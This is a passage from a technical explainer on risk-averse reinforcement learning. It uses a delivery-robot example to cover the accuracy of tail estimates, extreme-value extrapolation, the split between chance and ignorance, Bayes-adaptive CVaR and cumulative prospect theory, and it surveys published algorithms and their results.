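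Nested CVaR can also require much more data as the number of steps grows. Du, Wang and Huang (2023) gave regret bounds for it under the name iterated CVaR. Their bound can grow exponentially with H unless every state the agent can reach is reasonably likely, because the nested value can depend on an extremely unlikely sequence of events that the agent can't evaluate without data on it. The factor of N^(H−1) in Ruszczyński and Zhang's bound arises similarly, because each step can multiply the probability of a bad state by up to N.

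The bounds for CVaR, nested CVaR and entropic risk described here assume tabular problems, in which the agent keeps a separate estimate for each of a limited number of states and actions. Ruszczyński and Zhang instead describe states by a fixed set of features, which allows larger problems if the features represent the values well. None of these bounds covers the neural networks in the maze, driving and landing experiments. Tamar and colleagues' theorem guarantees that policy gradients converge to a local optimum when returns are continuous, but it does not bound the number of episodes needed.

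## How accurate are learned distributions in the far tail?

If a disaster occurs with probability p in each episode, the chance that it never occurs in n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. An agent therefore needs about 3/p episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster. Estimating p with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 disasters, or 100/p episodes.

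| Probability per episode | Episodes for a 95% chance of one disaster | Episodes for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 100 million |

Even after 10,000 episodes without a disaster, a rate of 3 in 10,000 is still plausible.

### Limits built into the algorithms

Distributional algorithms add their own errors, even with unlimited data. C51 can't represent a loss beyond the lower end of its fixed range, and widening the range makes the grid coarser. Suppose the delivery robot's designer sets the range from −2,000 to 10, so the 51 atoms are 40.2 apart. C51 splits the long route's certain return of 5 between the atoms at 10 and −30.2, putting about 12% of the probability on the lower one. The mean is still 5, but the estimated CVaR at 5% is −30.2 instead of 5.

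QR-DQN has no fixed range, but its resolution is limited. With 200 quantiles, the lowest is at the 0.25% level and represents the worst 0.5% of outcomes. If the short route's crash rate is just under 0.25%, all 200 quantiles settle at 10. If it is just over, the lowest one settles at −200. The estimated CVaR at 0.5% jumps from 10 to −200, while the true value is about −95 in both cases. More quantiles would help, but Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues (2024) point out in *EX-DRL* that each one adds parameters to learn and raises the risk of overfitting. IQN accepts any quantile level as an input, but if training levels are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, only one in a thousand falls below 0.1% on average.

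All three algorithms also bootstrap: they build the target for one state from the estimated distribution at the next, so errors in the tail spread to earlier states. Suppose the robot makes ten short trips per episode, without discounting, and the chance of a crash is 0.2% per trip. About 2% of episodes then include a crash, and the true CVaR at 5% is 16. With 200 quantiles, the robot estimates a certain return of 10 for the last trip, because a 0.2% chance is too small to move the lowest quantile. The target for the ninth trip combines this estimate with another 0.2% chance of a crash, which is lost in the same way. The same error repeats at each earlier trip, so the estimated CVaR at the start of the episode is 100, the return without a crash. If the robot instead fitted the 200 quantiles to the total returns of complete episodes, four of them would correspond to crashes and the estimate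 would be correct.

With limited data, there is also sampling noise. Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, cite a standard result for the variance of an estimated τ-quantile from a large number n of samples:

$$\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n\, f^2}$$

Here f is the probability density at the quantile, and it is usually very low in the tail. With 10,000 samples of the heavy-tailed loss from earlier, which exceeds t with probability t^(−3), the standard error is about 1.5% of the threshold for the worst 5% of losses and about 10.5% of the threshold for the worst 0.1%.

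### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme value theory uses moderately bad outcomes to estimate the very bad ones. It usually counts losses, so in the formulas below L is the loss, −G, and higher is worse. The usual method, called peaks over threshold, works as follows:

1. The agent chooses a threshold u, such as the loss that 10% of episodes exceed, and records the excess L − u for each of those episodes.
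2. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses:

$$P(L - u > y \mid L > u) \approx \Big(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}$$

3. It uses the fitted values of σ and ξ to calculate the average loss in the worst fraction α of episodes, where α is smaller than P(L > u):

$$u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\Big[1 + \frac{s^{\xi} - 1}{\xi}\Big], \qquad s = \frac{P(L > u)}{\alpha}$$

The scale σ stretches the distribution, while the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is negative, the losses have an upper limit. At ξ = 0 the tail is exponential, and above 0 it follows a power law. If ξ ≥ 1, the average loss is infinite. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem justifies using a generalised Pareto distribution, because the excesses of most common continuous distributions approach one as the threshold rises.

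For the loss that exceeds t with probability t^(−3), the fit is exact. If 10% of losses exceed u, then u is 2.15, σ is 0.72 and ξ is 1/3. At a risk level of 0.1%, s is 100 and the formula gives the correct value, 15. In a sample of 1,000 episodes, about one is in the worst 0.1%, but about 100 exceed u and contribute to the fit.

The result depends heavily on ξ. If the average excess stays the same but the agent estimates ξ as 0, the formula gives 8.2 instead of 15. With an estimate of 0.5, it gives 22.6. One simple way to estimate the parameters uses the mean Ȳ and variance S² of the excesses:

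$$\hat\xi = \tfrac12\Big(1 - \frac{\bar Y^2}{S^2}\Big), \qquad \hat\sigma = \bar Y (1 - \hat\xi)$$

This estimate of ξ can never exceed 0.5, so it understates the heaviest tails.

A low threshold leaves many excesses, but they may not follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which biases the estimate. Raising the threshold brings the excesses closer to that distribution but leaves fewer of them, so the estimate becomes noisier. Statisticians often choose the threshold by eye, which is impractical when an agent needs a new one at every update. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, instead run a goodness-of-fit test at 20 candidate thresholds and use a rule to pick one. If no threshold is suitable, their algorithm averages the worst observed losses.

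### Comparisons with known distributions

Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, compared extrapolated estimates with exact values. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew 5,000 losses from distributions whose CVaR has a known formula, and estimated the average of the worst 0.1% as the data came in. In most cases, extrapolation was less accurate than a plain average at first and more accurate later. With few samples, the estimate of ξ sometimes came close to their cap of 0.9, where the factor 1/(1 − ξ) is 10 and a small error in ξ causes a large error in the result. Extrapolation therefore still needs a reasonable number of excesses, even though it was meant for scarce data. The same pattern appeared when an agent used the estimates to choose between five gambles.

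Somavaji NS and colleagues made a similar check for learned return distributions. They ran trained agents repeatedly from the same starting state in three simulated walking and running tasks, then compared the actual returns with the learned distributions. The average gap between learned and actual quantiles was 0.6 to 15 for their own method, which models the tail separately, and 22 to 87 for three methods without a tail model. This measure covers the whole distribution, so it can't isolate the accuracy of the worst 1%. Each agent also followed its own policy, and the returns of a cautious policy are easier to predict.

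They also argue mathematically that a separate tail model reduces the variance of extreme quantile estimates. If the model covers the worst 4% of outcomes, their formulas give a 33-fold reduction for the threshold of the worst 1%. However, the comparison treats the 4% threshold as known and assumes the tail model has as many samples beyond that threshold as the ordinary method has in total. Only 4% of samples fall beyond it, so for the same amount of data the reduction is about 1.3-fold.

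### Training with an extrapolated tail

Somavaji NS and colleagues use an actor-critic whose critic learns the return distribution. When the critic builds its targets, it replaces the worst 4% of the distribution with a generalised Pareto tail. In the running task, the agent had a 5% chance of a penalty of 50 at each step above a certain speed. It spent 2.9% of its time above that speed, compared with 17% to 41% for the other methods, and had the highest CVaR at the 5% level.

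These penalties weren't very rare. An agent that spends 100 steps above the speed limit has less than a 1% chance of avoiding them all. The results also depended on the settings. When the tail model covered the worst 10% instead of 4%, the agents spent 35% of their time above the limit. When the penalties varied continuously in size, agents trained with the method again spent the least time above the limit, but they had the lowest CVaR of the four methods.

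Davar and colleagues applied extrapolation to policy gradients. Their algorithm, POTPG, runs a batch of episodes and extrapolates the CVaR. It then changes each policy parameter slightly, runs another batch with the same threshold, and uses the difference to estimate the gradient. In a first test, the losses followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly, and the policy's single parameter controlled their scale. The agent minimised the average of the worst 0.2% of losses. With 2,000 losses per update, a plain average used only four. POTPG approached the best policy faster than the plain average did, and its advantage grew as the tail became heavier.

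Davar and colleagues then tested POTPG on hedging, which means trading to offset the risk of an option that a bank has sold. The agent chose what proportion of one type of risk to offset, aiming to minimise the worst 0.1% of losses. They estimated that the best proportion was about 60% by simulating a million price paths for each of several proportions. POTPG came closer to this than plain averaging did with 1,000 or 10,000 paths per update, especially with 1,000, but neither method converged to it. Both methods' estimates of CVaR are biased in finite samples.

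Malekzadeh and colleagues added a Pareto model of the worst 5% of returns to a quantile-based hedging agent. In a market with 50% annual volatility, they trained agents with and without the tail model to maximise CVaR at the 1% level. Over 5,000 test runs, the 1st percentile was −13.0 with the tail model and −14.6 without it, while the mean was slightly lower with it (−5.35 versus −5.25). At low and medium volatility, the two agents performed about equally well.

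Both the actor-critic and this hedging agent fit the Pareto distribution to quantiles that the critic has already learned. The fit can smooth and extend those quantiles, but it adds no information about disasters missing from the data.

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies extrapolation to constrained reinforcement learning, where the agent maximises its return while keeping a separate cost under a limit. Usually the limit applies only to the average cost. The paper's algorithm, EVO, adds a safety margin to the average, based on a Pareto fit to costs above that average. It also replays extreme experiences more often. In simulated navigation and movement tasks, EVO kept costs under the limit once it had learned the task, and it achieved higher returns than other cautious methods. A constant margin also kept costs under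 the limit but gave lower returns than the fitted one. In two navigation tasks, 10 to 20 samples were enough for a useful fit.

EVO's "zero constraint violation" refers to average cost, so single episodes can still exceed the limit. Gao and colleagues also use the average cost as the threshold for the fit, but the theorem behind it requires a high threshold. To get more data, they reuse costs from earlier policies and multiply each by the ratio of the new policy's probability for the action to the old policy's. This corrects the average but distorts the tail. For example, if the ratio is 2, a cost of 10 enters the fit as a cost of 20 that never occurred.

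### Neural policies and extreme market moves

POTPG needs a new batch of episodes for every policy parameter, which rules out large neural networks. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) removes this restriction by holding the threshold fixed and differentiating the CVaR formula directly, which gives the gradient for all the parameters in one pass.

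They trained two otherwise identical networks to hedge an option that pays out if a share price rises from 100 to above 140 within 63 trading days. Both minimised the worst 0.1% of losses, one with a plain average and the other with extrapolation. They then tested the networks on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 extreme ones, which came from the 0.1% of paths with the largest option payouts. The table gives the hedging errors, where higher is worse:

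| Hedging error | Plain, ordinary paths | Extrapolated, ordinary paths | Plain, extreme paths | Extrapolated, extreme paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

On ordinary paths, the networks with and without extrapolation performed almost equally well. On extreme paths, extrapolation reduced the mean error by 43%. Extrapolation still helped when Pérez Mendoza and Godin varied the number of training paths from 50,000 to 400,000, though more data didn't clearly improve either network.

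They caution that the second test is conditional on an extreme market move, so it isn't evidence of an equal reduction in overall risk. A saving of 7.46 on one path in a thousand changes the overall mean by less than 0.01. The extreme paths have the largest payouts, but not necessarily the largest hedging errors. In a separate comparison over four training runs, both methods were trained to minimise the CVaR at the 0.1% level. Extrapolation lowered it faster and more steadily at first, but the two methods were roughly equal after about 20 of the 50 rounds of training.

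### When extrapolation fails

Extrapolation assumes that the disaster follows the same pattern as the losses above the threshold. Suppose the robot's ordinary losses come from delays and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2. A fit to these losses puts the average of the worst 0.01% at about 20. If the robot also has a one-in-10,000 chance of a crash with a loss of 200, the true average is at least 200. There is a 37% chance that no crash occurs in 10,000 trips. The fit would then look excellent, because delays contain no information about crashes.

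The method also needs losses that vary in size. On the robot's short route, every crash produces a loss of exactly 200. If only crashes exceed the threshold, the variance of the excesses is zero and the formula for ξ divides by zero. Pérez Mendoza and Godin also don't allow ξ to fall below 0, so when losses have an upper limit, their method can extrapolate past it.

The fit can also become outdated when the agent's behaviour or environment changes. As its policy improves, the agent may stop incurring the moderate losses that the old fit relied on, leaving a rarer kind that it has hardly seen.

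None of these training experiments includes a disaster whose cause is absent from the data. In Pérez Mendoza and Godin's market, the extreme losses come mainly from sudden price jumps, which have a different cause from everyday price changes, but about 2.5% of paths contain a jump, so even the smallest training set had more than 1,200 of them.

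## Is the agent averse to chance or to its own ignorance?

Suppose the delivery robot has made 3,000 trips on the long route, each returning 5, but only three on the short route, each returning 10. A distributional algorithm that fits this record perfectly assigns a 100% probability to a return of 10 on the short route, so the robot takes that route at any risk level. The learned distribution would be the same after 3,000 safe trips, because it describes the spread of the observed returns and not the amount of evidence behind them. Three safe trips are weak evidence, since even with a crash rate of 60%, the robot would have a 6% chance of completing all three.

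In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019) point out that the quantiles a neural network learns are themselves uncertain in situations unlike the training data. The variance of the quantiles then mixes chance (aleatoric uncertainty) with ignorance (epistemic uncertainty).

### Measuring ignorance

A Bayesian agent represents its ignorance as a probability distribution over models of the environment. It starts with a prior and updates it with each observation to get a posterior. Suppose the robot's prior treats every crash rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The posterior mean of the crash rate is then (crashes + 1)/(trips + 2), which is 20% after three safe trips.

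The table compares four ways to value the short route at a risk level of 5%. "CVaR over models" takes the expected return under each crash rate and averages it over the worst 5% of the posterior. "CVaR over both" treats the unknown crash rate and the chance of a crash as a single gamble.

| Trips on the short route | CVaR of recorded returns | Mean over models | CVaR over models | CVaR over both |
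|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, no crashes | 10 | −32 | −121 | −200 |
| 1,000, with 20 crashes | −74 | 5.6 | 3.4 | −78 |
| 100,000, with 2,000 crashes | −74 | 5.8 | 5.6 | −74 |

The long route is worth 5 throughout. A robot that is averse only to its own ignorance, like the robust robot earlier, avoids the short route after 1,000 trips but takes it after 100,000. A robot that is averse to both chance and ignorance never takes the short route.

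An exact posterior is usually too hard to compute for large problems. A common substitute is an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same data from different starting weights. The networks tend to agree near the data and disagree far from it, so their disagreement is used to measure ignorance. However, after training on three safe trips, the networks may all predict a return of 10, whereas the Bayesian robot was cautious after the same trips only because its prior allowed for crashes.

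### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, split the variance of a prediction with a standard identity. For the return G and a model M drawn from the posterior, it reads:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = E_M\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid M)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_M\big(E[G \mid M]\big)$$

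The first term is the variance due to chance within each model, averaged over the models, and the second is the variance of the expected return across models, which is due to ignorance. After three safe trips, the robot's total variance of 7,056 splits into 5,880 from chance and 1,176 from ignorance. After 1,000 trips with 20 crashes, about 904 comes from chance and 0.9 from ignorance.

Depeweg and colleagues also give an entropy-based version that measures ignorance by how much an observation is expected to reveal about the model. This helps an agent decide which data to collect.

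Their networks represent ignorance by a distribution over the weights, and chance by an extra random input. To evaluate a policy, they draw several sets of weights and simulate several runs with each. The spread within each set measures chance, and the spread between the sets' averages measures ignorance. The agent minimises its expected cost plus a penalty at each step t:

$$\sqrt{\lambda_I^2\, \mathrm{Var}_M\big(E[c_t \mid M]\big) + \lambda_C^2\, E_M\big[\mathrm{Var}(c_t \mid M)\big]}$$

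Here c_t is the cost at that step, and the designer chooses the weights λ_I for ignorance and λ_C for chance.

Depeweg and colleagues trained policies from fixed records of two simulated systems and found that the best weights on chance and ignorance differed between them. On a benchmark modelled on industrial plants, a policy that ignored both risks had a high real cost because the model's predictions became inaccurate after about 20 steps. Penalising ignorance alone gave the best trade-off between cost and model error, and adding a penalty for chance made it worse. On a wind turbine simulator, policies with a strong penalty for chance gave the best trade-offs, probably because turbulence strongly affects the turbine's cost.

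Clements and colleagues apply the split to return distributions. They train two quantile networks, A and B, as approximate draws from a posterior. If y_i is a network's estimate of the i-th quantile, then

$$\text{ignorance} \approx \tfrac12\, \mathrm{mean}_i\,\big(y_i^A - y_i^B\big)^2, \qquad \text{chance} \approx \mathrm{Cov}_i\big(y_i^A, y_i^B\big)$$

Suppose network A puts two quantiles at 0 and 10, and network B puts them at 4 and 6. The estimates are 8 for ignorance and 5 for chance, where the chance estimate is the covariance between the two networks' quantiles. An agent that used the variance of a single network instead would estimate chance at 25 from A or 1 from B. The covariance is more reliable because independent errors in the two networks tend to cancel.

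The agent lowers an action's value in proportion to its estimate of how much the outcome depends on chance. It then adds random noise in proportion to its estimated ignorance, which makes it try unfamiliar actions more often. In a test on a small grid, wind had a 5% chance of blowing the agent off a cliff edge. The path along the edge returned 4.8 on average, while the safe path always returned 4. Over 30 training runs, ordinary QR-DQN fell most often. Two risk-averse versions learned the safe path, but the one that used a single network's variance overestimated the role of chance, took longer to find the path and fell more often while learning.

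*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses a similar split between chance and ignorance to choose which past experiences an agent should learn from again. *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (2021) adapts the split to systems that advise doctors.

### Where the split is unreliable

Even an exact split between chance and ignorance can be far off when data is scarce. After three trips, the robot's estimate for chance is 5,880, nearly seven times the true value of 864, because it averages over many crash rates well above 2%. More data shrinks the estimate for chance too, although chance is supposed to be what data can't reduce.

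Approximate methods add their own errors. Depeweg and colleagues found that the split between chance and ignorance depended on how they approximated the posterior. One setting agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, and others did not. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the same kind of network can fit its training data well and still split the uncertainty wrongly, because different combinations of weights and random inputs can explain the data equally well.

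Bootstrapping causes another problem, which Clements and colleagues acknowledge. When an agent learns from its own estimates for the next state, disagreement between the networks measures ignorance about that one-step target, not about the whole return. If the robot has often driven to a junction but rarely beyond it, the two networks may give the junction similar but wrong values.

### Aversion to ignorance alone

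Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ignorance matters more than chance in tasks such as driving, where they consider the systems nearly deterministic. They apply exponential utility to each model's expected return. With the signs used here, the agent maximises

$$-\frac{1}{\beta} \log E_M\big[e^{-\beta E[G \mid M]}\big]$$

The inner average removes the effect of chance, so if the agent knows the true model, the value is the ordinary mean. The paper also defines a CVaR over models, as in the robot's table.

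Their experiments give little support for either objective. On a grid, the risk-averse agent behaved almost exactly like the risk-neutral one, with only a minor difference in falls. In an option-pricing task, the CVaR agent and the agent with β = 0.001 were overly cautious, while agents with β = 0.01 and 0.1 behaved much like a risk-neutral agent. In theory, a larger β should make the agent more cautious, not less, so noise in training may explain the differences.

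### Bayes-adaptive CVaR

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies one static CVaR to both uncertainties. It uses a Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose state includes the history of the episode and therefore the agent's current posterior. The adversary in CVaR's dual form can make bad models more likely, bad luck within a model more likely, or both, as long as the combined increase is at most a factor of 1/α. At a 5% level, where the limit is 20, it could make a dangerous model four times as likely and a crash within that model five times as likely.

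The RA-BAMCP algorithm searches a tree of possible futures in which the agent chooses an action, the adversary changes the probabilities, and the next state is drawn at random. The adversary has infinitely many options, so the algorithm adds them to the tree gradually and uses a statistical model to pick promising ones. It runs 100,000 simulations before the first action and 25,000 before each later one.

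In the first test, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. It doesn't know the probability of winning, which is the same in every round. Its prior for that probability has a mean of 91% but puts most of its weight near 0% and 100%, so the probability is usually very high and occasionally very low. An agent that assumed a 91% chance of winning each round would put the probability of six straight losses below one in a million. Under the prior it is about 1.9%, because if the chance of winning is low, it stays low for all six rounds.

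In the second test, a car crosses a town whose four types of road have unknown travel times. The table gives each method's CVaR over 2,000 episodes.

| Task and risk level | RA-BAMCP | Best other risk-averse method | Risk-neutral planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, 3% | 9.98 | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| Betting, 20% | 20.09 | 20.77 | 17.07 |
| Driving, 3% | 23.51 | 23.92 | 5.56 |
| Driving, 20% | 27.76 | 24.70 | 21.46 |

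RA-BAMCP had the best score in one case and came close to the best in the other three. In the betting game, the method with the closest score took 8,620 seconds to compute a policy, while RA-BAMCP took 18 to 79 seconds per episode. In the driving task at 20%, RA-BAMCP's mean return was 38, compared with 50 for the risk-neutral planner.

The theory behind the search extends Chow's decomposition, which Hau and colleagues later proved wrong for choosing policies. The flaw carries over because a task with a known model is a special case of the Bayes-adaptive problem. The scores in the table are still valid because they come from actual returns, but the search is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

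### Joint aversion with fixed data

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't test its guesses, so it may choose unfamiliar actions that its model wrongly rates highly. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, use risk aversion to prevent this. Their algorithm, 1R2R, trains an ensemble of models on the data and then generates imaginary experience:

1. It starts from a state in the dataset and picks an action with the current policy.
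2. It draws several possible next states from the ensemble.
3. It reweights them towards the worst. With ten candidates and CVaR at 20%, it picks one of the two with the lowest values.
4. It adds the result to a synthetic dataset and trains the policy on real and synthetic data together.

The reweighting happens at every step, so the objective is nested risk. If the models' predictions are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ_C from chance and σ_I from disagreement between the models, the penalty is proportional to √(σ_C² + σ_I²). An action with σ_C = 3 and σ_I = 4 therefore gets the same penalty as one with σ_C = 5 and no disagreement. The agent avoids the errors described above because it doesn't need to separate the two sources of uncertainty.

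The method's test tasks were exchanging currency before a deadline and choosing drug doses for simulated HIV patients. In the table, CODAC is an earlier risk-averse method that learns a return distribution, and RAMBO is Rigter's risk-neutral method with an adversarial model.

| Method | Currency, CVaR at 10% | Currency, mean | HIV, CVaR at 10% | HIV, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
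| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

On the currency task, most of the benefit came from aversion to chance, since a single model did almost as well as the ensemble. On the HIV task, removing risk aversion lowered even the mean. The same happened in several robot simulations with no chance in them, where training without risk aversion often became unstable. Aversion to ignorance can therefore improve results even for a designer who cares only about the average.

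These results have two weaknesses. Rigter and colleagues tuned 1R2R by running it in the test environment, which a designer with only a fixed dataset couldn't do. Each model also predicts a normal distribution, which fits rare disasters poorly. A normal distribution with the short route's mean and variance has a CVaR of about −73 at the 1% level, while the route's true CVaR is −200.

### The conflict with exploration

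When the data are fixed, an agent loses no chance to learn by avoiding the unknown. If it can still gather data, avoiding the unknown also keeps it from learning more. The robot that is averse to ignorance values the short route at −121 after three trips, so it stays on the long route and its estimate never changes. It would do the same if the short route were perfectly safe. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis likewise conclude that risk-averse policies explore less. In the betting game, RA-BAMCP at the 3% level finished with 10.00 on average, so it hardly ever bet. It could have learned something about the odds from a small bet, but at that risk level even a small loss was unacceptable.

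Optimism has the opposite effect, because it raises the value of whatever the agent knows least about. The two attitudes are compatible if the agent is averse to chance and optimistic about what it doesn't know. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, for agents that maximise reward while keeping the CVaR of a separate cost under a limit. In a version of the Guarded Maze, they found that an existing risk-averse agent could get stuck and take neither path when the guard was rare enough. They attribute this to the agent overestimating the cost of the long, safe path and then never exploring that path enough to correct the estimate.

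Their method, ORAC, collects data with a separate policy that scores actions by the average of two reward estimates plus the disagreement between them. ORAC also trains several networks to predict the quantiles of the cost, averages their predictions, and subtracts their disagreement from each average before calculating CVaR. The weight on cost rises when this optimistic CVaR is above the limit and falls when it is below. ORAC found the long path in the maze, and McCarthy and colleagues report better trade-offs between reward and cost in simulated navigation and building energy management. However, the agent can break the limit while it is learning if it underestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions.

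An agent can also learn about danger in a harmless setting first. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) introduces CARL, which trains an ensemble of models across many simulated environments without telling the agent which one it is in. The environments might differ, for example, in the width of the car. In a new environment, the agent plans cautiously, which the paper compares to an experienced driver taking extra care in an unfamiliar rental car. As the agent updates its models, its predictions become more certain and it needs less caution.

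The reward-based version of CARL scores each plan by the worst half of its predicted rewards. The catastrophe-averse version subtracts a penalty based on the share of models that predict a catastrophe at each step. The catastrophe-averse version did better. When a simulated running robot lost the use of its front foot, it reached a reward of about 1,400 within ten episodes, compared with nearly 1,200 for the same kind of model without caution and 750 for the reward-based version. In a driving task, the agent trained on cars between 0.05 and 0.1 wide and then had to steer one 0.2 wide around a corner. Only the catastrophe-averse version made the turn, by driving more slowly and swinging wider.

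Caution didn't prevent failure when test conditions differed greatly from training. In a pole-balancing task, the agent trained on poles up to 0.8 long, and nearly every method failed in every episode with poles of 1.5 or longer. CARL only delayed the failure. Its catastrophe-averse version also needs a designer to label dangerous states during training, so it has no direct way to learn about dangers nobody labelled.

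## Do people weigh risk this way, and should agents copy them?

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) describes how people choose, whereas CVaR and exponential utility are rules for how an agent should choose. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) sets out the theory, reviews the experimental evidence and reports a new experiment. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often the status quo. They give losses more weight than equal gains, and they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

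Expected utility can't explain some common choices, whatever the utility function. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a version of the Allais paradox about policies for traffic lights. Most people, they write, prefer a certain throughput of 1,000 vehicles to a policy that gives 10,000 with 10% probability, 1,000 with 89% and 100 with 1%. But most people also prefer a 10% chance of 10,000 to an 11% chance of 1,000, when the throughput is otherwise 100. With a utility function u, the first preference implies that 0.11u(1,000) is greater than 0.1u(10,000) + 0.01u(100), and the second implies the opposite.

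### The delivery robot under prospect theory

CPT has a value function for outcomes and a weighting function for probabilities. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, the value of an outcome x, measured from the reference point, is

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion. The exponent makes each further unit of gain or loss matter a little less than the one before. The weighting function is

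$$w(p) = \frac{p^{c}}{\big(p^{c} + (1-p)^{c}\big)^{1/c}}$$

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

| Probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 17.0% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 45.4% |
| 98% | 87.1% | 91.5% |

The theory is "cumulative" because these weights apply to the probability of doing at least as well, or at least as badly, as a given outcome. The worst loss gets the weight of its own probability. The next worst gets the weight of the two probabilities combined, minus the worst loss's weight. An earlier version, from 1979, weighted every outcome separately, which could make a gamble look better than it was. Prashanth and colleagues give the example of 20 equally likely outcomes from −10 to 180. If the function overweights 5% probabilities, it overweights all 20 outcomes, and the total can exceed the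 true average of 85. CPT avoids this and satisfies monotonicity.

With a reference point of 0, the delivery robot's short route has a value of

$$0.871 \times 10^{0.88} - 0.0624 \times 2.25 \times 200^{0.88} = -8.3$$

The long route has a value of 5^0.88, or 4.1, so the robot takes it. Either loss aversion or probability weighting alone would produce this choice. The table also includes the lucky route from earlier, which returns 1.6 on 98% of trips and 211.6 on the other 2%.

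| | Short route | Lucky route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5 |
| CPT value | −8.3 | 10.4 | 4.1 |
| Sure return with the same CPT value | −4.4 | 14.3 | 5 |

The robot avoids rare losses and seeks rare gains, but it takes risks when losses are likely. Suppose it is stuck and a tow truck costs 100. If it tries to free itself instead, it has an even chance of losing nothing or losing 240. Trying is worse on average and in the worst case, but the robot tries because that option has a CPT value of −127, compared with −129 for the tow.

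Now suppose the owner has already written off 240 for the robot and treats that loss as the reference point. The tow is then a sure gain of 140, with a value of 77, and trying is an even chance of gaining 240, with a value of 52, so the robot calls the tow truck. The actual outcomes haven't changed, but each is now measured as 240 higher, and that reverses the choice. A cash-invariant measure can't produce this reversal, because adding a constant to every outcome shifts the value of each option by the same amount.

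The median parameters don't capture every pattern that motivated the theory. In the first traffic example, they give the uncertain policy more than twice the value of the certain 1,000, although people usually choose the certain option.

### Why there is no ordinary Bellman equation

Static CPT applies the two functions once, to the total return of an episode. The value of a later state then depends on how much the agent has already earned, because earlier rewards affect whether the total is a gain or a loss. Adding past reward to the state solves this, but the probability weights still don't combine across steps. For example, a loss with a 0.25% probability gets a weight of 1.6%. If a warning comes first with a probability of 5%, and the loss follows the warning with a probability of 5%, weighting each step separately gives 11.1% of 11.1%, or 1.2%.

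The best policy may also choose at random. Suppose job A returns 10 with 60% probability and job B returns 25 with 10% probability, and both otherwise return 0. Their CPT values are 3.6 and 3.2. Choosing between them with a coin toss has a value of 3.9, because it leaves a 5% chance of returning 25, and CPT gives small probabilities of large gains extra weight. If the coin picks B, the agent would prefer to switch to A, so the plan isn't time-consistent.

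Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with deterministic rewards and a finite horizon, the agent needs to know only the current state, the time and the reward so far. They also note that other researchers made dynamic programming work again by applying cumulative prospect theory to each period's cost and adding up the results, which changes the objective.

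### Learning from simulated episodes

Prashanth and colleagues were the first to combine CPT with reinforcement learning, and they search for a good policy directly. To estimate a policy's CPT value, they run n episodes and sort the returns. The k-th worst loss gets the weight w(k/n) − w((k − 1)/n), and gains get weights in the same way, starting from the largest. If one trip in 50 ends in a crash, the crash gets a weight of 6.2%.

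Their algorithm improves the policy using simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). It nudges every policy parameter up or down at random, runs a batch of episodes, then nudges each parameter the opposite way from its original value and runs another batch. The difference between the two CPT estimates gives a rough gradient for all the parameters. The estimates are biased in finite samples, so the batches have to grow during training.

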